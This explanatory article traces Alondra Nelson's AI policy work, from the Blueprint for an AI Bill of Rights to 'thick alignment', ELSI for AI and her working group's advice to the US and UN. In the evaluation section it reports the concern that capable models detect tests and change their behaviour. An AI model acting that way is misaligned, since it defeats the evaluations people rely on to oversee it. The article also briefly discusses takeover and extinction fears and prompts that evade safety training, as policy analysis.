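# Alondra Nelson and AI safety, from the AI Bill of Rights to a sociotechnical agenda

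## What was the AI Bill of Rights, and what did "AI safety" mean in 2023?

Alondra Nelson is an American sociologist who studies science, technology and inequality. At the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science, she led the drafting of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Published in October 2022, it sets out five protections for people subject to decisions made by software. She left government in early 2023, just as AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, became front-page news. Most people in the field then worked on the technical behaviour of advanced models. Nelson argued that they should also study the people, institutions and power around the models, an approach she later called "thick alignment".

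### From genetics to the White House

Nelson describes her work on human genetics as her bridge to big data and then to AI. Her mother had been an army cryptographer and worked on IBM mainframes. Nelson planned to go to medical school until she discovered anthropology at the University of California, San Diego, where the department also required students to take biology and archaeology. Her later research on sickle cell anaemia examined both the laboratory science and the affected communities. She became Columbia University's first dean of social science, then president of the Social Science Research Council. In 2019 she joined the faculty of the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, and she returned there after her time in government.

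Sources disagree about when Nelson left OSTP. Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*, dates her time there from 2021 to 2023. The host who introduced her in the University of Virginia's *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson* said she left in the fall of 2022. In Nelson and Green's *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026), a podcast interview, Nelson says she served "just over 2 years", which suggests she left in early 2023, since the Biden administration took office in January 2021. The 2022 date probably marks the end of her time as OSTP's acting director. Data & Society's *AI Bill of Rights Program* (2023) lists her as acting director from 2021 to 2023, but she held that post for only part of the period. She was deputy director under Eric Lander in October 2021, and was deputy director again, after her time as acting director, when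 she signed the release-day post by Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

### A year of consultation

The idea had precedents in both parties. Obama's staff had published white papers on big data and AI, and Trump issued an executive order in December 2020 directing federal agencies to use AI that respected the nation's values. Nelson complained to her University of Virginia audience that nobody had worked out what such phrases meant in practice.

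The public part began on 8 October 2021 with an opinion piece in *Wired*, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*. Lander and Nelson (2021) argued that Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and now needed one to guard against powerful technologies. The rights they suggested included a right to know when AI influences a decision about your civil rights and a right to recourse if an algorithm harms you. To enforce such rights, they suggested that the government could refuse to buy products that failed to respect them, or lawmakers could pass new laws to fill the gaps. The piece invited anyone to respond by email.

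Fewer people wrote than the staff had expected, but Nelson's team also held what they called office hours, two hours every Tuesday when they would talk to anybody who asked. She told Green that the callers included companies, academics, rabbis and high school students. The official record, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Listening to the American People*, also lists six public panels with outside co-hosts, two listening sessions with more than 300 participants, 130 written responses to a formal request for information, and private meetings with groups including DeepMind, Meta and the American Civil Liberties Union.

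The process was more public than usual for a White House science office, which Nelson describes as a place where experts write memos for other officials. But the formal request covered only biometrics, meaning technologies that identify people or infer things about them from faces, voices and movements. Most of the responses came from companies, trade associations, universities and advocacy groups, and the few hundred participants were a small sample of a country of 330 million. Nelson said that everything in the resulting document was already familiar in AI policy circles, but that it mattered because the White House was now saying it.

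### Five protections and a refused mortgage

OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources and services. Its definition of "automated system" is deliberately wide and includes ordinary software as well as machine learning. The examples in the appendix include credit scoring, loan allocation, and programs that estimate house values for mortgage lenders. Nelson used home loans as an example in 2021 and was still using them in 2026. For instance, a bank might turn down a mortgage applicant after a scoring program rates her a poor risk.

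The first principle is "safe and effective systems". Before relying on the program, the bank should test it under conditions close to real lending and compare it with the existing procedure, including the performance of human loan officers. Afterwards the bank should keep checking whether the program's predictions come true and let independent evaluators examine the program. If the program does worse than the loan officers, the bank has to have the option of not using it.

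The next protections are against algorithmic discrimination. Even if the program is never given the applicant's race, it may use her zip code as a proxy, or stand-in, for it. Lander and Nelson had pointed out that a mortgage algorithm can readily infer the link between zip codes, race and poverty, and so carry decades of housing discrimination into the present. The bank should test its data for correlations with demographic traits, remove any proxies it finds, check whether outcomes differ between groups, and choose the model with the least adverse impact. OSTP cited a real model that priced student-loan refinancing partly on education and job history. It was much more likely to quote higher prices to applicants who had attended a historically Black college, even after controlling for other credit-related factors.

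Data privacy matters to the applicant if, for example, the bank refused her because of a debt that belongs to someone else. The bank should collect only the data it strictly needs, and she should be able to see her file and correct it. Because personal finance counts as a "sensitive domain", the bank should also regularly audit the quality of its data.

She needs notice and explanation to find the error at all. She must be told, in language she can follow, that a program took part in the decision, who is responsible for the program, and why it counted against her. Existing law already required some of this. Two federal statutes, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, require lenders in certain circumstances to notify people they turn down, and the federal consumer finance regulator had said that a lender must still give a specific explanation when it uses an algorithm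 it does not understand.

The last principle covers human alternatives, consideration and fallback. The applicant should be able to reach a person who can look at her case promptly. If that person overrules the program, the bank should update all its systems with the new decision and try to prevent the same mistake from happening again. The right to avoid the program altogether is weaker because it applies only "where appropriate", which depends on what people can reasonably expect in the setting.

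OSTP described the five principles as "an overlapping set of backstops", and the mortgage case shows how they overlap. If testing missed the mistaken debt, the explanation would reveal it and a human reviewer could correct it.

### Not law, but already about safety

None of this bound the bank, because the Blueprint's opening disclaimer describes it as a white paper that "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government, and an applicant who sued would have to rely on existing lending and civil rights statutes. The *Wired* piece had discussed procurement rules and new legislation, but a year later OSTP took no position on pending bills. Agencies did announce actions on release day, 4 October 2022, which Nelson (2022), in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*, called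 "only a down payment". Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) described American regulation of the technology as minimal or nonexistent, which was fair for AI as such but a little too strong for lending. The Blueprint later informed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded.

OSTP put safety first on the list before the word became contentious, which is important for the argument Nelson later made. OSTP's examples show what it meant by unsafe. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed worse than its designer had claimed, and its false alarms caused "alert fatigue". A delivery company put AI cameras in its vans, and the system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost some of them a bonus.

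In both cases the faulty prediction causes only part of the harm. The rest comes from overloaded hospital staff, or from a company that ties pay to a camera system's output. Taking a sociotechnical view means treating a technology and the people, organisations, incentives and laws around it as one system. Nelson gave a simple version of this view in her launch speech, saying that a company whose hiring algorithm screens out qualified women might need better data or a redesigned algorithm, and might also need to rethink how it hires.

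None of the examples under the first principle involves an AI system that escapes human control. Within months, many people who talked about AI safety had that danger in mind.

### The quarrel of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the Blueprint. Similar language models had existed for years, but anyone could use this one. Some American schools banned it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories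 included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Extinction is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale. Many of those who worried about it worked on alignment, which means making an AI system act on the goals or values it is meant to have. They feared a powerful system with the wrong goals that nobody could stop.

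The pause letter angered another group of researchers, who had spent years working on the harms AI was already doing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) set out the grievances of both camps, which they label Ethics and Alignment. They warn that the labels are caricatures and that many people fit neither.

Researchers on present harms start from the people automated systems have already injured, who tend to have the least power to object. They see a biased algorithm as a symptom of existing prejudice and inequality, so they think work on the model alone will not fix the cause. They hold developers responsible for what they build. Most of them think uncontrollable AI has a negligible chance of arising in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. They therefore objected to the letter on the grounds that a speculative danger was taking limited money,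 talent and regulators' attention away from real victims. Some added that the people talking about extinction were too well-off to be affected by any lesser AI harm.

The other side argued that AI capabilities were growing quickly and unpredictably, and that no known method could ensure that a very capable system's goals would be compatible with human ones. They expected that if development continued, somebody would eventually build autonomous agents that no one could control. The victims would be everyone alive and the generations who would have come after them, whose interests these researchers also count. On those premises, even a modest probability of extinction deserves a great deal of effort, because extinction, unlike a bank's unjust refusal, can't be reversed. Bristow and colleagues describe the worry that working only on present harms would be like rearranging the deck chairs on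 the *Titanic*.

Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely it is that people will be unable to control AI, which Bristow and colleagues call arguably one of the root differences. Evidence about what AI systems can do ought to narrow that gap over time, but the camps also differ in what they value. Someone could take the risk of runaway AI quite seriously and still think that public money should go first to people who are being wronged now. Yet the two sides agreed on more than the tone of the 2023 debate suggested. Both thought that technology companies usually failed to take responsibility seriously, and they supported many of the same regulations.

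They also argued over vocabulary. Bristow and colleagues note that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that discrimination by police software is not a safety matter for the people it affects. "Alignment" is ambiguous too, since a system might follow people's stated goals, their preferences or their real interests, and these can conflict within one person and even more between many. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) found both meanings of safety in policy when he compared the Blueprint with SB 1047, a California bill aimed at mass casualties and other very large damage from advanced models. A system could meet either standard and fail the other. The mortgage program, for example, poses no threat of mass casualties but could go on refusing people by zip code for years.

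## What does Nelson mean by sociotechnical safety and thick alignment?

In July 2023, Nelson joined the debate over the meaning of AI "safety" with *AI safety on whose terms?*, a one-page editorial in *Science* written with Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University (Lazar and Nelson 2023). The editorial started from the rapid spread of large language models, which had left people both excited and worried. Many were looking to the field of AI safety for answers. The big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research, even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on advanced models and was planning an international summit. Lazar and Nelson thought companies and governments were setting too narrow an agenda for a young field. They called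 the prevailing technical approach inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical one could "truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI".

They thought it left out questions about how to hold AI companies accountable and how to govern a technology that might transform society, according to the reading list in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024). An engineer can't answer either question by improving a model. For example, a company could train its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests more often and, in the same month, dismiss the staff who handle harassment complaints. You would have to look at both decisions to know whether its users were any safer.

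The word "only" makes the editorial sound more hostile to technical research than it was. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says that he and Nelson were criticising a narrow technical approach and wanted more sociotechnical work. After a workshop on the subject that he helped organise, Stanford Ethics in Society reported his view that the best hope lay in combining "deep technical work" with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. He was calling for an addition to technical research, and not a very unusual one, since Data & Society points out that safety engineers have a long history of working this way.

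### From thick description to thick alignment

Nelson was already using the phrase "thick alignment" a month before the editorial. When she introduced a panel at the Institute for Advanced Study on 6 June 2023, an attendee wrote down the phrase, followed by "a la Geertz", in the notes *2023-06-06 at IAS* (2023). This is the earliest known record of it. The notes also list extinction among the risks of AI, alongside discrimination and the disruption of people's work. Nelson developed the idea of thick alignment at greater length in a lecture at Oxford on 19 October, almost certainly in 2023, since she later told Green that she had given it "a couple of years ago".

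Clifford Geertz was an anthropologist and the founding professor of the school at the Institute for Advanced Study where Nelson now works. He took the term "thick description" from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle's example was a boy who quickly shuts one eye. A thin description records only that his eyelid moved, while a thick description also includes whether he twitched, winked at a friend or was making fun of somebody else's wink, which you can't work out without knowing something about the boys. Geertz thought anthropologists should approach whole cultures this way. As the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* puts it, he wanted them to study in the village as well as studying the village.

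Nelson told Green a story that shows why this matters for technology, although she didn't tell it to explain the term. After Hurricane Katrina, well-meaning innovators filled schools in New Orleans with computers, thinking they were giving the children the best education available. Researchers who talked to the children found that they felt they had got laptops and iPads because nobody cared about them enough to send teachers, a problem that testing the laptops would not have revealed.

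Thin alignment, as the lecture uses the term, is the technical work of encoding values into an AI system. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind the raters prefer. Brian Christian, who wrote a well-known book on the alignment problem, described a weakness of such methods on the June panel. According to *2023-06-06 at IAS*, he said they assume there is some average set of values to discover and treat disagreement between people as noise.

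Nelson thinks "value" is the hard part of "value alignment". At Oxford, she defined thick alignment as a sociotechnical analysis of AI that describes systems in context, including their uses, incentives, power and meaning. This analysis would "both reflect and constitute human values". The word "constitute" reflects her view that people are still working out what they want from AI, so engineers have no finished list of values to copy into a machine. She wants the people AI affects to take part in working this out.

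A thick description of a dispute doesn't settle it. Suppose parents, teenagers and a company disagree about whether a chatbot should act as a friend. A careful study will show why they disagree, but somebody will still have to decide. Nelson proposes letting the affected people deliberate, as her team tried to do in its year of consultation on the Blueprint. Kyle Van Oosterum, the philosophy student who wrote the Institute for Ethics in AI's account, connects this with the idea in liberal philosophy that anyone who exercises power over people must justify it to them in terms they could reasonably accept. That gives a standard for judging the decision, though people can also disagree about what is reasonable.

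At Oxford she called the alignment approach "much too narrow". She was harsher when she later spoke to Green, describing thin alignment as the "bare minimum" and saying that the work in AI safety wasn't really about alignment at all. This is a little unfair to the field. Christian told the June panel that all the alignment researchers he knew were reading political science to understand how groups make decisions.

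### What a developer would do differently

ChatGPT's release is the clearest example of what Nelson would change. At the University of Virginia, she recalled telling Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that she wished the company had taken another day, week or month to talk to teachers first. Without altering the model, OpenAI could have given them some warning and prepared teaching materials with them. She thinks this would have spared schools the panic that followed, in which some ran pupils' essays through detection software that didn't work.

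Nelson wants developers to discuss values early, or "upstream" as she calls it, and to include people from outside computer science. She also wants them to keep asking the same questions after release, because a flaw in the data may be harmless when someone wants a poem in the style of Shakespeare but dangerous in health care. Other members of the June panel made practical suggestions that fit this approach. Miranda Bogen, who had worked at Meta, wanted developers to document whole systems instead of isolated models. She also warned against leaving engineers to choose metrics alone, since every metric has values built into it. William Isaac of DeepMind distinguished general tests of a model from tests of a particular application.

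Nelson gives developers questions to ask but no procedure for answering them. A company that wanted to practise thick alignment would have to decide how many people to consult and what to do if their advice would delay the product.

### The chatbot and the teenager

Her main example in the interview with Green is young people who become attached to chatbots, which in some cases ends in self-harm or suicide. In 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. *An ELSI for AI* (Nelson, 2025) describes the case as the first known wrongful death lawsuit against the company.

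Developers working on thin alignment would write test messages about self-harm, check that the model refuses dangerous requests and suggests a helpline, and retrain it if it doesn't. Nelson accepts that the chatbots in the news have probably been through a similar process. They are "to some degree, aligned", in that a given range of inputs produces fairly reliable outputs. But the tests cover the uses the developers had in mind. Many people use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and a teenager who confides in one every night for months is using it quite differently from someone who asks it a question.

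Nelson regards this as very natural behavior, so a company that took the thick approach would have expected it before launch. It might have asked psychologists, parents and teenagers what was likely to happen. It could then have considered whether children should get the same product as adults, whether its profits depended on keeping them talking, and who would step in if a user was in danger.

Nelson says that thick alignment would not end risk or harm, only that people would at least have thought about it. That might have led to age limits or to tests of weeks-long conversations, which might have protected some users. It would not have stopped a company that saw the danger and released the chatbot anyway because its competitors were about to release theirs, and Nelson blames that race for much of the problem. Some of the remedies also belong to thin alignment, such as training a model to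 behave safely throughout a long conversation, which is ordinary technical work once somebody notices the need for it.

Nelson acknowledges that there is no comprehensive data on how often AI fails. She groups the lawsuit with other incidents from what she calls AI's "cruel summer". In one, Trevis Williams reportedly spent more than two days in jail after facial recognition software misidentified him, although he looked obviously different from the suspect and location data put him miles from the crime.

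### Learning from genetics

Nelson is also troubled by the public response to the chatbot cases, in which people are stuck arguing about whether the chatbot or the child was to blame. She thinks they would be better prepared if AI had something like ELSI, the research programme on ethical, legal and social implications that began with the Human Genome Project. The project set aside part of its budget for scholars to study questions such as genetic discrimination while the science was still under way. *Participation at the core*, a Making Science Public blog post by Brigitte Nerlich, lists four principles for Nelson's AI version: ethics research integrated with the technical work, sustained funding, community engagement, and rigorous gathering of evidence.

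Her favourite evidence for the value of ELSI is the case of He Jiankui, the Chinese researcher who edited the embryos of twin girls born in 2018. She concedes that nobody stopped him. But there had been so much discussion of the ethics beforehand, she told Green, that the international community said almost immediately that the experiment was wrong.

Two of the scientists who had to respond largely support her account. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, recall that they heard the news when they arrived in Hong Kong for an international summit on gene editing, where Dr He was due to speak. In 2015 the organisers of the previous summit had declared that using heritable editing in patients would be irresponsible until scientists had dealt with the safety issues and there was broad agreement in society. The 2018 committee judged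 the experiment by that statement. It let Dr He present his work, and Baltimore condemned the work from the lectern immediately afterwards and told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

The years of discussion helped the scientists reach a verdict quickly but did not prevent the births. It is less clear that ELSI deserves the credit, since national science academies convened the summits. The 2015 statement told scientists to hold off from one particular procedure, but with chatbots there is no such obvious act to rule out. Companies can legally sell conversation with a machine, and whether it does harm depends on who is talking and for how long. Even with decades of preparation, people might not have agreed quickly about the Raine case.

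ELSI also has doubters within genetics. A funder can pay scholars to write about ethics without changing how laboratories work. *Invigorating ELSI* (2025), a short survey in *Trends in Genetics*, describes the programme's impact on policy as still controversial after 35 years. Nelson's answer, according to Making Science Public, is that community engagement must be central to an ELSI for AI.

Nerlich agrees with that aim but thinks it will be harder to achieve than it was in genetics. Most people can roughly picture DNA as a code and gene editing as snipping. In a language model, developers make many of the critical choices when they decide what the system should optimise, and few outsiders can follow the mathematics of the optimisation. Companies control the technology and move fast. Most public engagement so far has concerned AI's uses and interfaces, while experts have kept the core design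 to themselves.

Nelson's view of the pandemic suggests a partial reply. She told Green that experts tried to reassure people about vaccines by explaining how a spike protein works, when they should have started from people's fears for a child or a grandmother. By the same reasoning, parents don't need to understand optimisation to tell a company what they fear a chatbot will do to their daughter. But somebody then has to turn "don't let it cut her off from her friends" into a training target, and that person usually works for the company. Nerlich suggests that new specialists could translate between the public and the engineers. Nelson puts her hope in projects that let very large numbers of people deliberate together, because she thinks only the public's own size can match that of the companies.

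### Three fallacies at the Elysée

On 10 February 2025, during the Paris AI Action Summit, Nelson had about three minutes to make her case to heads of government and chief executives at a dinner President Macron hosted at the Elysée Palace. JD Vance, the American vice-president, was also there. The next day he told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Nelson (2025), in *Three Fallacies*, told the guests that AI can deliver efficiency and scale, but that people mistake these for its purpose, which should be to benefit people. She rejected the idea that countries must choose between safety and progress, or between rights and innovation. She also said that public benefits are not inevitable, and that leaders would have to bring them about together with the people whose lives AI could change. In *Alondra Nelson, Biden’s Head of Science and Technology Policy,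 talks AI*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, she later illustrated this last point by saying that typing "healthcare" into a chatbot does not improve healthcare.

Nelson's argument about trade-offs is the least convincing part of the speech. She said that environmental standards had led to the development of catalytic converters and that regulation had made aircraft safer. These examples show that rules can push engineers to invent things. She made a similar point to Green when she said that basketball would not have Steph Curry's artistry without the constraint of the three-point line. But a rule that encourages invention can still involve a trade-off. Catalytic converters, for example, add to the price of a car. Her position on Reimagining the Internet was easier to defend. She said there that societies make trade-offs all the time, sometimes badly, and that AI is not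 so special that good government can't manage the trade-offs it involves.

### Manufactured ignorance

People can't deliberate about a system they know nothing about, and Nelson accuses AI companies of profiting from that ignorance. She calls this "algorithmic agnotology". The historian Robert Proctor uses "agnotology" for the strategic production of ignorance, as when tobacco companies spread doubt about whether cigarettes cause cancer. Nelson was using "algorithmic agnotology" by the autumn of 2024, when she complained to the University of Virginia audience about developers who say they made these systems and have no idea how they work. She called that answer unacceptable unless winning the race to market is all that matters.

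By the time of her public lecture at Harvard in April 2026, Nelson had made this charge more precise. The abstract in Harvard's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more research could reduce, from stochastic uncertainty, which concerns things nobody can know in advance. Nelson argues that AI companies blur the two. For example, a company can test whether its chatbot gives worse advice towards the end of a long conversation, but it may be unable to predict the exact words of the next reply, since chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If the company hasn't run that test and answers questions about long conversations by saying that AI is unpredictable, it is treating something it could find out as something nobody can know.

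The distinction is useful, but Nelson needs more evidence to show that companies blur it on purpose. Much of what happens inside a large model also puzzles independent researchers, who have no product to sell. Nelson bases her analysis on company statements, media coverage and scholarly literature, whereas historians of the tobacco industry had internal documents that showed what the companies knew. In *Field Theory*, her essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Nelson (2026) still calls opacity a "political and economic strategy", but she also argues that companies decided to release systems they did not fully understand, and this point does not depend on their motives.

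### Who gets to define the future

*Field Theory*, published in May 2026, extends the argument well beyond chatbot design. Nelson wants social scientists to influence public choices about AI by studying it while companies are still building it, instead of documenting the damage afterwards. She draws on older theorists to show what social scientists should look for. In *The Negro Artisan* (1902), the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois recorded how automation displaced Black craftspeople and argued that new technology deepened inequality without political protection. In the 1960s, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse worried that people were coming to accept efficiency as an end in itself, until they could no longer imagine another way to live.

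Marcuse's worry leads Nelson to ask which futures the choices made in developing AI are making possible and which they are closing off, a question that thick alignment had left mostly in the background. A company could consult everyone affected by a new product and adapt it to their values without giving them a say in whether society should be heading towards that kind of product. Nelson doesn't think the answer to her question is settled, and in the same essay, she points to research on communities that contested scientific tools or found their own uses for them.

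She took up the subject again on 22 October 2026, in a talk about "futures" and "who gets to build them". For the previous 18 months she had been reading the manifestos of technology companies and investors. Hendrix and Tucker (2026), in *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, record that she began with one from Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel co-founded. The manifesto is a lament for a future that never came, including a car from 1958 that was supposed to run on a small nuclear reactor. In Nelson's retelling, its explanation is that people lost their nerve. That explanation overlooks the possibility that most people didn't want a nuclear-powered car. Nelson enjoys the manifesto's jokes, but she had already told Reimagining the Internet that the futures on offer from the technology industry "aren't big enough", because nobody has imagined more equality or justice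 in them.

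## What did Nelson advise governments to do, and where did catastrophic risk fit?

Nelson's advice to governments was more concrete than her writing about values, and she gave most of it jointly with others. In 2023 she convened the AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group wrote two papers for the US Commerce Department and one for the United Nations. Nelson also sent the Senate her own statement and sat on a UN advisory body. The group treated catastrophic risk as one danger among many, and Nelson left extinction out of her Senate statement.

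### Signatories from both camps

The Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Policy and Governance Working Group* explains why the group formed. Researchers, companies, officials and members of the public were all calling for AI governance, but they had different worries. The group placed these on a "continuum" that included bias, lost jobs, security flaws and "catastrophic outcomes". Its members agreed that present harms and neglected risks "on the horizon" both needed urgent attention. All three papers repeat this in slightly different words. This position was useful in 2023 because signatories didn't have to say whether present harms or future risks should come first.

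Twenty-one people signed the first paper, in June 2023. Several were known for studying harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji had audited commercial facial recognition for racial and gender bias, and Rumman Chowdhury had led Twitter's work on the ethics of machine learning. Others came from the side that worried about advanced systems. Samuel Bowman was an alignment researcher, Ben Garfinkel ran the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Helen Toner was then on OpenAI's board.

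The 17 signatories of the UN paper of September 2023 included Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. The last paper, in March 2024, had 23 signatories, including Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement. Some members belonged to neither camp, such as Karine Perset, who worked on AI policy at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

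Everyone signed in a personal capacity. Only eight people, including Nelson and Toner, signed all three papers. Raji and Chowdhury signed the two from 2023 but not the one from 2024. The papers therefore reflect what a changing group could agree on, which may be less than any of them wanted.

### Evaluation, access and disclosure

The first paper answered a request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on communications policy. The agency had asked how to hold AI developers accountable. In *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), the AI Policy and Governance Working Group said that developers and those who use their systems should bear the burden of demonstrating that their products are "safe and effective", the Blueprint's phrase. The group asked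 for more evaluation of AI systems, more access for outsiders and more disclosure. It called these mechanisms "sociotechnical" a month before Nelson and Lazar's editorial in *Science*.

The group divided evaluation into three kinds. A capability assessment covers everything a system could plausibly do, even if only in exceptional cases. Testers may give the model a little extra training, called fine-tuning, to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. A robustness assessment checks whether the system behaves acceptably every time, especially under the worst conditions. An impact assessment forecasts the effects of a particular use and later records what happened.

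Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to advise patients about their medicines. A capability assessment would test whether the chatbot could also explain how to make a poison. To assess its robustness, testers might ask the same question in several dialects to see whether some patients would get worse advice, or try to write prompts that get around its safety training. An impact assessment would check whether patients still rang a pharmacist when they needed one, which nobody can find out by examining the chatbot alone.

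Both camps could have recognised their concerns in this scheme. The group listed "bias, misalignment, dangerous capabilities, or potential misuse" among the things evaluators should look for. It also reproduced tables from each side's research. One came from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Garfinkel co-wrote, and another from *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which Raji co-wrote. *Model Cards* proposes a standard fact sheet on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

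The group also warned that tests might mislead, because highly capable systems were increasingly able to detect what a test was for and "manipulate their behavior accordingly". Its evidence for this was thin. It linked to a paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, best known for finding that larger models tend to repeat a user's own opinions back to them. That shows models adapting to the person asking, but not recognising a test. Still, the worry was serious, and it came straight from alignment research. If a model can behave well only while people are examining it, a good result proves little. The group asked the government to pay for better methods.

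Outside researchers need access to a system to test it, but many companies' terms of use forbid audits. The group urged the government to scrutinise those clauses, though it did not ask for a ban. It wanted the government to mandate technical access to systems used in high-stakes areas, and to encourage access to others through tax breaks or purchasing. Researchers who audited a system in good faith would have a "safe harbor", or legal protection from lawsuits and retaliation. Companies could have one too if they fixed the problems auditors found. The group took that idea from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, one of the laws that already protected the refused mortgage applicant. It also suggested that agencies could hire an independent evaluator whenever they bought an AI system.

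On disclosure, the group wanted standard documentation, continued evaluation after release, and public databases of harms. The documentation would have to include at least the reporting that the Blueprint asked for under each principle. The government could eventually make certification a condition of its contracts, which would have given parts of the non-binding Blueprint some force.

The group was vaguer about what should happen when a system fails. It wanted policy to "encourage or require" evaluations. For people who fear a catastrophe, the most important use of those evaluations is to decide whether a company can release a model, but the group named no result that should stop a release.

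### Small delays for open models

In June 2023 the Working Group put off the difficult subject of open-source AI, saying it needed a broader conversation. It said governments might have to limit access to trusted people to prevent misuse and "potentially catastrophic harms". Early in 2024 the Commerce Department asked about this subject. Some companies were publishing their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards.

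The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Open Foundation AI Models* (2024) recommended "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests in proportion to the risk. It opposed wholesale restrictions and favoured policy that leans towards openness. Open models let more people look for flaws and may keep a few companies from controlling the technology. But a developer who discovers a new danger after publishing a model's weights can't take them back.

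The group again included the concerns of both camps. Some of the dangers it considered were already well studied, such as bias, images of child sexual abuse, and help with chemical or biological weapons. It called others "emergent" because they might arise from capabilities that nobody yet understood, including those of AI agents that act on their own.

Much of the group's practical advice concerned ways to release models that were neither fully open nor fully closed. A developer could release a model in stages, or let researchers study it on the developer's own computers without giving them a copy. The group also wanted a shared database of flaws, like the one cybersecurity specialists use, so a company could learn when a competitor's similar model had failed.

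President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had singled out models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The group thought a single computing threshold was inadequate. The image generator Stable Diffusion 2, for example, took far less computing power to train than many prominent language models, but the group thought its risks still could not be ignored. The group recommended also considering what a model can do and how much people rely on it.

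The group favoured limiting decisions about weapons to a small circle of experts and authorised bodies, because open discussion might spread dangerous knowledge, but it wanted many more people to take part in decisions about bias and effects on society. That is a sensible limit on the broad participation Nelson asks for in thick alignment, but she seldom mentions it in her lectures.

Hendrycks and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and argues for them, both signed this paper. Both could accept the word "friction" because the group did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before the government should forbid its release.

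### A statement to the Senate

On 24 October 2023, Nelson (2023) set out what she wanted Congress to do in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*. She signed it alone, which makes it the best evidence of her own priorities that year. It was a written statement to an invited forum, not testimony at a committee hearing. More than 150 experts took part in the series of forums, according to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, which the senators who ran the forums wrote later.

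Nelson listed seven points of "burgeoning consensus". The first five, on safety, privacy, notice, opting out and discrimination, are slightly altered versions of the Blueprint's principles. Her list omits the words "where appropriate" from the right to opt out, which makes it stronger, but also omits the rights to an explanation and a human reviewer. The last two points were new and likely to appeal to senators of both parties: AI should work for national security, not against it, and the United States should help set international standards instead of having others set them.

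Nelson asked for laws to protect personal data, to authorise or fund risk assessment and auditing, and to prohibit algorithmic discrimination. She also wanted basic consumer protections, a legal duty of care, and measures to stop the same large companies from dominating the market. She admitted that people who agreed on the principles might disagree about "a specific policy lever", which was a large concession because most of a legislator's work is choosing between such measures.

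Nelson wrote that it was "not the time to pause" and that Congress should act. She didn't name the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and the line may have been partly a warning to senators not to delay. But she also argued that the lack of regulation was "handcuffing innovation", so she evidently wanted development to continue under rules.

In her statement, Nelson cited the harms of lost jobs, misinformation, wrongful imprisonment, refused mortgages and threats to elections. They might get worse, she wrote, but "we know they're already affecting us today". She did not mention extinction. This omission doesn't prove that she dismissed the danger, because the forum was about innovation and the Senate held a separate one that December on what it called doomsday scenarios. She did, however, mention national security and international standards.

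In their roadmap, the senators listed areas of agreement that they thought deserved consideration. The roadmap did not enact any of the laws Nelson had requested.

### Advice to the United Nations

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the United Nations on Global AI Governance* (30 September 2023) advised against relying on a single new international body to govern AI. The group thought the world already had enough principles and needed to put them into practice. It told the UN to begin by reviewing which existing organisations could take on more work. It said anyone proposing a new body should explain what gap it would fill by listing the problems, checking who was already dealing with them, and identifying where the UN could add something.

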